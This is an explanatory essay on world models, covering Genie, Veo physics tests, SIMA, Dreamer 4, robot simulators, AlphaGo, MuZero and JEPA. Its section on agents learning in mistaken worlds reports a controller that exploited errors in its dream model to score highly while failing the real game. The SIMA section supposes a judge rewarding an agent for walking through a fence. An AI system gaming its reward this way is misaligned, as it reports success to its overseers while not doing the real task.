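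The models did better with new combinations of familiar things. Each video in one simulated world showed four of eight kinds of object, and the researchers held back ten combinations for testing. The share of test videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10% as the training set grew from 6 combinations to 60. This helps explain why Veo's videos look so good. When a model is trained on a large part of the internet, its training data covers most everyday speeds and materials, and most requests only combine them in new ways.

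Kang and colleagues' models were tiny by today's standards, and their error rates don't apply to Veo. More recent work supports a weaker version of their conclusion. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) gave a video model further training with rewards for obeying Newton's laws. The model then did better than an ordinary version on higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than it had trained on. So video models can extend a rule to unfamiliar cases, although in this experiment the researchers supplied the rule through the rewards.

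*PhysWeep* (2026) tests ready-made video generators for the same copying by requesting specific physical values inside and outside the familiar range. The generators often produced nothing that could be measured. For example, the open model LTX-Video produced one usable clip in 110 attempts at a pendulum outside that range.

### What the eye can't check

Hassabis's inference is partly sound. A system that correctly shows a rock sinking in ten of twelve videos has very probably learned something about rocks and water. The June 2026 survey *World Models* describes this as learning regularities that correlate with physical behaviour, without enforcing physical laws. But Hassabis wants a world model for planning, and a planner depends on quantities that a viewer can't judge.

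The cup from earlier stands 12 centimetres from the edge of a table, and each push slides it 5 centimetres. A video in which each push slides it 6 centimetres would look just as real. But a robot that relied on the video would calculate that two pushes take the cup to the edge, when they actually leave it 2 centimetres short.

Mass is harder still to judge by eye. Suppose two identical compressed springs each push a block across the same surface. Friction stops a block after a distance

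d = k·s² / (2·μ·m·g)

where k is the stiffness of the spring, s how far it was compressed, μ the friction coefficient, m the mass of the block and g the acceleration due to gravity. A block with twice the mass goes half as far. In *Principia* (2026), which tests video models on relations of this kind, one model made blocks of different mass travel similar distances. Another test has a solid and a hollow cylinder rolling. On the same slope the solid one should arrive first, in about 13% less time if the other is a thin shell. One model got the order right, and another left both cylinders standing still. If a video showed a tie, few viewers would object.

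Understanding physics also requires predicting how the result of one event affects the next, which any plan with several steps depends on. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when a scene involved several laws in succession, for example when the speed at the end of a fall determines what happens in a collision. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

A test of understanding should therefore change the cause while keeping the picture almost the same, then change the picture alone. With the springs, researchers could first show the model each block sinking into a cushion, which reveals its mass, and then have it generate the push from a prompt that doesn't mention the result. They would measure the distances over many attempts, with masses inside and outside the everyday range, and repeat the test with the blocks painted different colours. If the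 distance halves when the mass doubles and stays the same when the paint changes, the model has captured the relation between mass and motion. If the distance depends on the paint, the model has learned what such scenes look like.

Comparing pairs also addresses a fair objection from Wiedemer and colleagues. They regard their success rates as a lower bound because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better one. A poor prompt would affect the light and heavy blocks alike, so it could not easily explain why a model makes them travel the same distance.

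## What world models has Google DeepMind built, and what can agents do in them?

Google DeepMind's Genie models, unlike Veo, respond to actions while they generate a scene. A person or an agent presses a key, the model generates the next frame, and the next key press can depend on what that frame shows. The company announced four generations of Genie between February 2024 and October 2026. It has also trained a Minecraft agent inside a world model and turned Veo into a simulator for testing robots.

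The company calls these systems steps towards AGI. Its main reason, given by Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) in *Genie 3*, is that generated worlds offer an "unlimited curriculum" for training agents. At Davos, Hassabis gave a different reason, that AGI needs a world model to plan. If agents need a world model only for training, researchers would need one to build AGI, but the finished system might not contain one.

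### How the first Genie learned actions from video

Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model learned from a record of the driver's actions at each moment, which internet videos seldom include. A clip of a platform game, for example, shows the character jump but not which button the player pressed. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) showed how to learn a controllable world from video alone.

The Genie team collected 55 million 16-second clips of two-dimensional platform games and kept the best 6.8 million, about 30,000 hours. The clips ran at ten frames a second and measured only 160 by 90 pixels. Genie has three networks.

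The tokenizer compresses the video by replacing small patches of each frame with tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. Each token also carries information from earlier frames, which improved the generated video.

A second network works out the missing actions. During training it receives the frames so far and the next frame, and has to describe the change with one of just eight codes. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the next frame without seeing it:

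code = encoder(frames so far, next frame)

predicted next frame = decoder(frames so far, code)

A choice among eight codes carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a whole picture, so the encoder has to use the codes for whatever helps the decoder most. In a platform game this is usually the player's move, because the decoder can predict the scenery from earlier frames but not what the player will do. No one labelled the codes with actions such as "jump", but Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning from one scene to the next. They compared working out what the codes do to learning the buttons on a new controller.

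The third network, with 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters, predicts

p(tokens of next frame | tokens of past frames, codes of past actions)

This is the reinforcement learning definition of a world model, with frames in place of states. During training, a program hides at least half of the input tokens on average, and the network learns to predict the frames from the rest. After training, the researchers keep only the second network's list of codes, and the player chooses the codes in place of the network. The third network fills in a new frame over 25 rounds, the tokenizer turns the tokens back into a picture, and the process repeats.

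To measure how much the codes mattered, Bruce and colleagues generated clips with codes inferred from a real video and again with random codes, then compared the fourth frame of each with the real one. On platform games, the inferred codes brought the frame 1.91 decibels closer to the real one, so random codes produced roughly 55% more squared error. A separate model trained on videos of robot arms did slightly better, at 2.07 decibels. The researchers left the recorded motor commands out of its training, but its codes still came to represent movements such as up, down and left. The model also generated a bag of crisps that changed shape as the arm handled it.

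Inferring actions from their results has a drawback for Hassabis's purposes. Suppose a video shows a finger pushing a cup. The code could mean "the finger pushes" or "the cup slides", because either would help the decoder. A model that learned the second meaning could show a sliding cup on request, but a robot couldn't use it to predict whether a push would move the cup. This ambiguity is mostly harmless in a platform game, where one character does nearly everything, but it could be serious in a kitchen where many things move at once.

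*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) compares two rebuilt versions of Genie for a simple platform game called CoinRun, one that inferred the actions and one that received the true ones. The first recovered all seven of the game's actions, but the second produced better pictures and was easier to control.

Bruce and colleagues also used CoinRun for their main agent experiment. They used the action network to assign codes to an expert's actions in videos of the game, and trained an agent to predict the expert's code from each picture. They then matched codes to buttons using a small set of recordings that included the real button presses. With as few as 200 of these examples, the agent scored as well as one trained entirely on the expert's real actions. Genie had almost certainly not been trained on CoinRun, so the codes carried over to a new game. But the agent learned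 from recordings of the real game and never practised in a world that Genie had generated, so the experiment provides little evidence about the unlimited curriculum.

The first Genie would not have been a good place for agents to practise, because it ran at about one frame a second and could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of footage. Bruce and colleagues also warned that it could "hallucinate unrealistic futures".

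### From platform games to worlds with sound

Later versions became much more realistic and responsive.

| Model | Announced | Worlds | Speed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | 2D platform games | About 1 frame a second | 16 frames of memory |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 3D, from one image | Real time only at lower quality | Up to a minute, usually 10–20 seconds in the examples |
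| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 3D at 720p, from text | 24 frames a second | A few minutes, with about a minute of visual memory |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 3D with sound, from text or an image | Real time | Up to two minutes reported |

Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, a group that included Hassabis, switched to diffusion, the noise-removal method that Veo uses. Genie 2 generates one compressed frame at a time from the past frames and the latest keyboard or mouse action. To make the controls more responsive, it uses a standard technique called classifier-free guidance. The network makes one prediction with the action and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

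output = without action + w × (with action − without action)

where w is greater than 1. This suits a game, in which the player wants the character to respond. It is less suitable for planning, because it can make an action's effect stronger or more certain than the footage suggested.

Genie 2 could also redraw places that had gone out of view. Decart and Etched had released Oasis, a generated imitation of Minecraft, a month earlier. Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Genie 2*, noted that a player who looked straight up at the sky in Oasis would look down again at a completely new world. Genie 2 still made mistakes, and Parker-Holder and colleagues published a few of them. In one, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing. In another, a character switches from snowboarding to parkour. The ghost would be the more serious error for a planner, which has to work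 out what would have happened without its actions.

With Genie 3, people could explore a photorealistic world in real time. They could also type in an event, such as a change in the weather or a new character, while exploring. Genie 3 ran at 24 frames a second and could use details from a minute, or 1,440 frames, earlier. It did this without storing a three-dimensional map, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that this consistency emerged from training.

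A user can add a storm to the scene by typing, but the agent inside it can perform only a limited set of actions, mostly moving around. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list this as a limitation, along with difficulty modeling interactions between several independent agents, reproducing real places accurately, and producing legible text.

Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) announced in *Project Genie* on 29 January, the week after Davos, that adult Google AI Ultra subscribers in the United States could use an experimental web app based on Genie 3. The app limited each world to 60 seconds and left out typed events. Rivas and colleagues warned that worlds might not follow real-world physics and that characters might be slow to respond. Google later let users start from American locations in Street View.

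Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced the successor on 27 October in *Genie 4* (2026). Genie 4 adds sound and more natural human movement, and uses Gemini models to steer complicated events. Trusted testers had access first, and AI Ultra subscribers got it on 18 November, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4 is now available* (2026).

It is unclear whether Genie 4 lasts any longer than Genie 3. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the earlier limit. But Google DeepMind had already promised a few minutes when it announced Genie 3, and its *Genie 4* page gives "around a minute of continuous interaction". Gangwar may have been comparing Genie 4 with the 60-second limit in Project Genie. The two-minute figure may also measure how long a scene can stay consistent, and the one-minute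 figure how long the service lets someone control it. Either way, Genie's worlds have improved far more in appearance than in duration since 2025. The *Genie 4* page says that objects and details can still drift, especially in long sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around.

Google DeepMind again called the ability to explore such worlds a "key stepping stone" to AGI. In TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, the columnist Eric Hal Schwartz objected that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one. This is a good objection to treating Genie's pictures as proof of understanding, but a weaker one to the company's argument about training, because a pilot can learn a lot from a flight simulator that gets many details wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents can learn from Genie.

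### SIMA in Genie's worlds

Google DeepMind's SIMA is an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional games. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. In an early test, the researchers gave Genie 2 a picture of a forest with two houses, one with a red door and one with a blue door. They told SIMA to open each door in turn, and it did. They also sent it behind a house to see whether Genie 2 could generate a plausible back for it.

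The Genie 3 team repeated this with longer tasks. They gave the SIMA agent a goal but gave Genie 3 only the agent's movements, so Genie 3 had to generate whatever seemed to follow from each one. A video generator that also receives the goal may simply show the agent reaching it.

The demonstrations show that an existing agent can act in a generated world, but not that it learns anything there. Neither announcement gives a success rate.

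In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) built the next version of the agent on a Gemini model. It performed about twice as well in games as the original and could follow instructions in Genie 3 worlds it had never seen. It could also practise without human players. A Gemini model suggested a task, SIMA 2 attempted it, and Gemini estimated how well the attempt had gone. The team then trained a new version of the agent on these scored attempts, which improved its performance in an unfamiliar game and in worlds generated by Genie 3.

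This is the closest Google DeepMind has come to the unlimited curriculum. Hassabis told Fry that putting SIMA inside Genie could create an endless training loop, in which the system sets and solves millions of increasingly difficult tasks. In the published work, though, the agent is a game character that moves through short-lived worlds. The loop also has no built-in check against reality, because Genie generates the results and Gemini judges them. If Genie lets the character walk through a fence and Gemini counts the task as done, the training will reward that mistake.

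### Diamonds from recorded play

Dreamer 4 provides a better test, because its researchers could use the real environment, Minecraft, to check what the agent had learned. To find a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, without letting it practise in the game itself. The training had three stages. First, a world model learned to predict the next frames from the past frames and the player's actions. The researchers then trained the same network to choose actions as the human players had and to predict when a task, such as collecting wood, had succeeded. Finally, the agent played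 inside the world model, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat choices that led to predicted success.

In the real game, the agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of attempts and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It found a diamond in 0.7%, or about one in forty of the attempts in which it made an iron pickaxe. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from recorded play.

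I still put more weight on this experiment than on any of the Genie demonstrations, because training inside the world model improved the agent more than imitation alone did, and the improvement carried over to the real game. That result didn't depend on whether the generated frames looked convincing. The researchers also tested the world model directly by having a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building and using tools. The person completed 14, compared with five in Oasis.

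Dreamer 4 also eases the problem of missing action records. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of training video had recorded actions, the world model responded to actions nearly as well as when all of them did. If this holds for robots, a lab could train a model mostly on ordinary video and use a much smaller set of robot recordings to teach it what each motor command does. Those recordings would keep the model from confusing pushing a cup with seeing it slide.

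The world model learned from recordings of only one game, though, and the researchers tested the agent in that same game. The model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it may not retain what is in a chest or around a corner.

Dreamer 4 also doesn't plan in the way Hassabis described. It uses imagined trajectories in training, but doesn't compare them before each move in the real game. Its choices there still draw on the world model's internal representation. The experiment is evidence that a world model can help train an agent for long tasks, but not that the agent has to search through possible futures while it works.

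### Robots and driverless cars

A robotics team can also use a world model to test an agent. Tests on a real robot are slow because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, and a bad version of the software can break things. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Veo to respond to a robot's movements and to generate matching views from several cameras. The robot's control software uses the generated images to choose the robot's next movements, Veo generates the result, and the process repeats.

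The team tested eight versions of the software for a two-armed robot on five tasks, and checked the simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator accurately predicted which versions would perform better, even when the team edited the scene to include unfamiliar objects or backgrounds. It also predicted which kinds of change would hurt performance most. The team could also use the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk.

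Predicting how versions rank is easier than predicting how often each one succeeds. Suppose three versions succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real attempts, and the simulator predicts 50%, 35% and 20%. An engineer could use the simulator to pick the best version. But Hassabis's planning robots would need accurate success rates to decide, for example, whether they are likely enough to carry a full glass across a room without dropping it. Still, the team compared generated results with real ones on a large scale, which the Genie announcements don't do.

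Google DeepMind has also begun to try Genie 4 for robotics. In its published example, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. The company says this "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations". But the SIMA test had a safeguard that this setup lacks, because Genie was not given a description of what was supposed to happen. A video of a gripper lifting a cup may therefore show only that Genie followed the caption, not that the grip would have held.

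Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already uses Genie to simulate rare events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview with two of the Genie team. Waymo confirmed in its announcement, *The Waymo World Model* (2026), that it built the simulator on Genie 3. It adapted the model to generate lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers) as well as camera images. Its engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather and see how the scene unfolds.

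Genie suits this use because a dangerous moment on the road may last only a few seconds, which leaves less time for the simulated world to drift. Waymo also can't rely on meeting enough elephants in real driving. But simulations of rare events are the hardest to check. The simulator can show whether the driving software notices an elephant and brakes, but it is much less reliable for predicting what the elephant will do next.

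Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the research on Genie, told heise online that robotics teams were still working on basic control, such as gripping any object or walking on any surface. He saw the greatest potential for world models in the next stage, when robots have to understand how people behave in unpredictable situations. Google DeepMind lists accurate interaction between users and several independent agents among Genie 4's limitations, so Genie is weak in the area where he thinks robots will need it most.

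### When an agent learns from a mistaken world

Reinforcement learning makes errors in a world model more dangerous, because the agent keeps any behavior that earns a high score. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in 2018 with the game in which an agent dodges fireballs. When they made the predictive network's dream almost predictable, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the dream's monsters from ever shooting. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the dream but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random. When they made the dream more random, the controller's average fell to 918 steps in the dream but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

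A high score in a generated world can therefore mean that the agent is exploiting an error in that world. Adding randomness helped in this small game because the controller could no longer rely on one particular error. Genie's worlds are more varied, so it is harder to know which errors an agent might exploit. As with Veo, a viewer may not spot them, and a robot that has practised with simulated boxes that are too light could drop a real one.

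Drift makes this worse over long tasks. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, an earlier page about Genie 3, says that inaccuracies tend to increase the longer a world runs. An agent can practise picking up a cup in a minute, but clearing a kitchen takes longer and also requires remembering which cupboards are full. Developers could divide the job into short exercises, but the agent would then get little practice at the long-term planning that Hassabis wants a world model for.

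The computing power required also makes "unlimited" an exaggeration. Parker-Holder told heise online that each button press in Genie 3 has to travel to a cluster of Google's AI chips and come back as a finished frame with very little delay. An agent that needed ten million one-minute attempts to learn a skill would take 19 years of continuous simulation at normal speed, or about a week on 1,000 copies of the model. An ordinary game engine can often run much faster than real time and record exactly whether the agent succeeded. Genie's advantage is variety, since nobody has to build each world by hand. A narrower world model can need far less computing power; Dreamer 4 runs in real time on a single graphics processor.

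The most useful experiment would compare two robots trained on the same real recordings, one of which also practised in generated worlds. The case for training in Genie would be strong if that robot did better at unfamiliar real tasks, and by a wider margin than if it had practised in an ordinary simulator with the same amount of computing. The Genie announcements include no such comparison. The closest evidence comes from Dreamer 4's results in a computer game.

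Hassabis's hope for scientific simulation is further from what Genie has shown. The day after Genie 3's launch, Semafor's *DeepMind's new AI Genie 3 could change physics modeling* (2025) highlighted the realistic water in the demonstration videos, where waves crash against a barrier and throw up spray. An engineer designing that barrier would need to know the force of the waves, but Genie doesn't report it and nobody can work it out from the spray. Google DeepMind's weather models are closer to the specialized world models that Hassabis described to Fry. They learn from decades of weather data rather than from video, and meteorologists can compare each forecast with the weather that follows.

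## How would Google DeepMind combine language models with world models?

Gemini reasons in words, while Veo and Genie generate scenes. Hassabis wants a single system that does both, but at Davos he gave something closer to an order of priorities than a design. Foundation models would be the centre of the system, Google would add new components if scaling is not enough, and the separate abilities with text, images and video would eventually be combined in one model.

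Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether a model with a lot of hard-coded parts could count as AGI. Hassabis began with "No", then said it depended on how much was hard-coded. He was very interested in hybrid systems, which combine a neural network with another method. His examples were AlphaGo (which plays Go), AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) and AlphaEvolve (which uses an LLM to write and improve programs). But he said the system must learn, because he regards learning as "synonymous with intelligence". He would presumably accept a hand-written search procedure but not a hand-written list of facts about cups.

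The question came up again at Cannes in June 2026. According to 凤凰网's Chinese transcript, Reed Albergotti of Semafor asked Hassabis whether the path to AGI ran through models like Anthropic's Mythos, which work mainly on text and code and might soon improve themselves, or whether it needed a multimodal approach. Hassabis replied that his company was backing several routes at once and that a complete AGI would have to understand the physical world. Albergotti said he would take that as a no. Later Hassabis said that Veo and a newer model, Omni, would eventually feed back into the foundation models. This need not mean merging them, since Google could also do it by training Gemini on the video models' output.

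These were Hassabis's plans as chief executive, a post he left in August 2026. Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) that the company was restructuring after model delays and several prominent departures, so its plans may have changed.

### How AlphaGo searched

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used two neural networks to decide which lines of play to explore. The policy network, trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, gave each move a probability. The value network estimated who would win from a given position.

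A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used both networks to build up a tree of imagined games. In each simulation it started from the current position and kept following the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations from that position so far, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored the position partly with the value network and partly by playing a quick game to the end, then updated Q for every move that led to it.

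Suppose c is 1 and there have been 100 simulations. The policy network gives move A a high probability (P = 0.6), and the search has tried it 80 times with an average result of 0.50. The network gives move B a low probability (P = 0.1), and the search has tried it five times with an average of 0.55. The formula gives A about 0.57 and B about 0.72, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, the search will eventually have tried it more often than A. AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most, so it would then choose B even though the policy network rated A higher.

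AlphaZero, from 2017, learned without human games. It began by playing randomly against itself, and trained its network to predict the moves its search selected and the final results. As the network improved, so did the search, which then produced better training examples. In chess it beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

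Both programs had a perfect world model because DeepMind had programmed the rules of the game into them. For any sequence of fifty moves, they could calculate exactly where the stones would end up, although they could misjudge who was ahead. Nobody can write down rules that predict what happens in a kitchen that exactly.

### MuZero learned its own model

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searched in a similar way but had to learn how the game worked. It used three learned functions:

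latent state = h(recent observations)

next latent state, reward = g(latent state, action)

move probabilities, value = f(latent state)

The function h turns the real board or screen into a latent state. The search then uses g to simulate each move and f to choose which moves to explore, without going back to the real game. Training adjusts all three functions together. It runs g forward through the actions actually chosen in a stretch of recorded play, and penalizes wrong predictions of the reward, the eventual result and the moves the search favored.

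Training does not penalize the model for failing to reproduce the picture. If a robot learned about the cup on the table in this way, its latent state would need to include the cup's distance from the table's edge but could leave out the pattern on the cup. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a record across 57 Atari video games. It never generates an image, and of the company's game programs it comes closest to what Hassabis told Kantrowitz a robot would need.

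MuZero was also very inefficient, using 20 billion frames for each game in its main Atari experiment, more than ten years of play at normal speed. A video game can be restarted millions of times and always shows the score. Training a robot this way would be harder, because someone has to clean up and reset the scene after a mistake such as breaking a glass.

### AlphaEvolve and the value of an exact score

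AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses an LLM to make the proposals. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. Gemini suggests changes to the code.
3. A computer runs the changed program and scores it.
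4. The database keeps the better programs, along with some unusual ones that may lead somewhere later.

In this way AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm uses. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

Gemini can be wrong most of the time here because the scoring program discards bad suggestions, which makes this a good use for a model with patchy knowledge. But the system doesn't need to predict what a program will do, because it can run the program. For a plan in the physical world, a world model would have to replace that test, and its scores would only be estimates.

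Searching through more plans with an imperfect score can make the results worse. Suppose a world model scores plans out of 100, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points, and all the plans are equally good. The top-scoring plan out of 10 will be overrated by about 8 points on average, and the top-scoring plan out of 1,000 by about 16. The search favors the plans that the model overrates most, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller found a way to stop the monsters in its dream from shooting. AlphaGo and AlphaEvolve largely avoided this problem because a finished game has a definite winner and a program either gives the right answer or doesn't.

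Hassabis's precedents are good evidence that search can make a neural network much stronger when something reliable checks the results, but weaker evidence that a learned model of the open world can do the checking.

### Three ways to join the parts

Suppose someone asks a robot to move the cup as close to the edge of the table as it safely can.

In a single multimodal model, one network processes the request and the view of the table, predicts the results of possible pushes and chooses one. Its training on text about cups and its training on video of cups can influence the same prediction. World Labs has built a model partly along these lines. *Atlas* (2026) describes a network trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D, which combines all its inputs in a shared spatial context and generates up to a minute of video. It lists generating, reconstructing and simulating scenes as tasks,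 but not choosing actions. Planning with a single model may take a lot of computation if the model has to render every future it considers, and when it knocks the cup off, engineers may find it hard to tell whether it predicted badly or chose badly.

The second design keeps the LLM and the simulator separate. The LLM proposes "push, then push", the simulator predicts what happens, and the LLM compares the results. PAN 2 has roughly this structure. The Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released it in November 2026. gen-ai.news' *MBZUAI’s IFM Releases PAN 2, an Open 29B World Model* (2026) describes an LLM planner coupled to a network that renders the predicted outcome as video. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IFM de MBZUAI publie PAN 2, un modèle de monde ouvert* (2026), the LLM first writes the next state of the world as structured text, with events, timed actions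 and camera movements, and the simulator then renders up to 20 seconds of it.

On 100 tasks with several steps, PAN 2 completed the whole plan 34% of the time, the best result among six models, though MiniMax-H3 did better on single actions. The language model may help PAN 2 over several steps, much as Gemini's written predictions helped an ordinary video model on the Physics-IQ test. But if the LLM predicts what happens next and the video model only draws it, the LLM is doing most of the world modeling. Passing information between the two in words also loses detail. A robot can measure the force of a push, but "push gently" leaves out most of that information.

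A latent planner, the third option, works like MuZero. It turns the camera image into a latent state, predicts the latent state that each push would lead to, and chooses the sequence of pushes that ends nearest the goal. It can evaluate many more futures because it doesn't render them as images. Its drawback is that someone has to turn a goal such as "as close as you safely can" into a picture or a formula that the planner can compare with a latent state.

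Google could also mix the three. An LLM could choose the goals for a latent planner, or Google could train a single network that predicts both words and latent states.

### Where Google's models fit

Google has not yet merged its models. In late 2026, Google DeepMind's website listed Gemini, Gemini Omni, Veo, Genie and Gemini Robotics separately. Veo and Genie appeared under the heading "Specialized models", while Omni appeared beside Gemini, described as a way to "Create anything from anything".

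Gemini Omni is the closest of these to the single-model design. At Cannes, Hassabis described it as a tool for creative work and said its main advance was that users could keep one part of a result and change another by describing the change. Such editing has something in common with causal reasoning. To show what would happen if the finger were not there, a model has to remove the finger, leave the table unchanged and show the cup staying still. An editing tool can satisfy its users without getting that last part right, so Omni's success with film-makers would not show that it can plan.

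Gemini Robotics combines a language model with direct control of a robot. Google DeepMind announced version 1.5 in September 2025 as a pair of models. The first, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, analyses the scene, plans the steps in ordinary language and can call tools such as Google Search. In one of the company's examples, a robot looks up the local recycling rules before sorting rubbish. The second model turns each instruction and the camera images into motor commands, and can write out some reasoning before the robot moves. As the company described them, the two models plan in words and do not compare predictions of how the scene might unfold.

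Google has combined a Gemini model with Genie 4 for robot simulation. This is closer to the design with a separate simulator, but Google has presented it as a place to train and test robots. Dreamer 4 learned to act inside a latent world model and then played without searching. Google therefore has most of the parts Hassabis's argument calls for, but its published systems mostly use world models before the agent starts work, while he wants agents to plan with them as they work.

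### Why continual learning is a separate gap

Even an excellent world model may never learn anything new. Suppose the robot's model predicts that a push will move the cup 5 centimetres, but on a newly waxed table the cup moves 8. The robot sees the error after the first push and can plan again from the cup's new position. But if the model's network stays fixed, it will make the same wrong prediction the next time the robot pushes the cup on that table.

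A note in the context window ("pushes go further on this table") would help for a while, but the robot would soon need thousands of them, and a note can't easily hold a skill such as how to grip a wet glass. 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Hassabis, describes a need for memory, consolidation and not forgetting that long context alone cannot meet.

The hard part is learning new skills without forgetting old ones. Training on the waxed table changes the network's values to reduce the error there. Other skills depend on the same values, and the loss doesn't measure those skills, so the robot may get worse at ordinary tables. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but this becomes expensive if every robot or assistant is learning something different every day. Someone also has to check that the model is still safe after it changes.

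AlphaZero, the precedent Hassabis cited, had an easier task. The rules of Go never changed, self-play supplied as many new examples as the system needed, and every game ended with a clear result. He told Kantrowitz that the question was whether his company could blend this kind of learning with large foundation models.

The two gaps are related because a robot can learn from its world model's prediction errors. The difference between the predicted 5 centimetres and the actual 8 is a training signal that needs no human label. But an agent could learn continually without a world model, by forming better habits, so progress on one problem does not guarantee progress on the other.

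### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun agrees with Hassabis that an intelligent agent needs a world model, but disagrees with nearly everything else in the plan. He won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and ran AI research at Meta for about twelve years. He left in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), so LeCun, like Hassabis, has a commercial interest in his answer.

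He starts with what LLMs have failed to deliver. At Davos he said that LLMs had succeeded because "language is easy", Kahn reported. They can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He accepts that LLMs are useful and good with sequences of symbols, but doesn't think they lead to real intelligence.

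LeCun's next argument is about planning. He said he could not imagine an agentic system that was unable to predict the consequences of its actions. Jiang traces this view to a 2022 paper in which LeCun made world models the foundation for any machine that reasons, plans and acts in the real world. Hassabis could agree with most of LeCun's case so far, since the complaint about text does not apply to a model that also learns from video.

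LeCun's argument that does apply to Google's models is that a network should predict an abstract description of a scene instead of its pixels. When wind blows through a tree, nobody can predict where each leaf will be, and for most purposes nobody needs to, but a video generator has to put every leaf somewhere. LeCun thinks this wastes most of the network's effort on unpredictable, irrelevant details. He called pixel prediction a false problem in a talk at the ECCV computer vision conference in September 2026, according to 雷峰网's report *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

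The objection applies only partly to video generators. Veo works on compressed video rather than raw pixels, and it only has to produce one plausible arrangement of leaves, not the true one. But the compressed video must still contain enough detail to reconstruct the picture.

### Predicting descriptions instead of pictures

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an observation into a latent state. Another, the predictor, uses the latent state of what it can see to predict the latent state of what it can't:

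loss = distance between predictor(encoder(visible part)) and encoder(hidden part)

The hidden part may be a missing patch of a video or the next frame. Since the encoder produces both the input and the target, it can omit the leaves from both.

This freedom lets the encoder give the same numbers for every image. The predictor is then always right and the loss is zero, but the latent state contains no information about the world. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs has gone into preventing it.

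Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the approach at scale while LeCun, one of the team, was still at Meta. They trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters to fill in missing parts of more than a million hours of internet video. To prevent collapse, they took the targets from a second copy of the encoder, updated slowly as a running average of the first.

Up to this point, the model had not been trained on data about actions. The team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The clips included failures and had no task labels. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next latent state from the current one and a movement of the arm.

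To use it, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The planner tries 800 random movements in the latent model, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal's latent state, samples new movements around those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes another picture, and the planner starts again.

The researchers tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. The figures are averages over ten attempts in each laboratory.

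| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Oddly, the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it. Each task had only twenty attempts, so the overall advantage over Octo is more reliable than the result on any one task.

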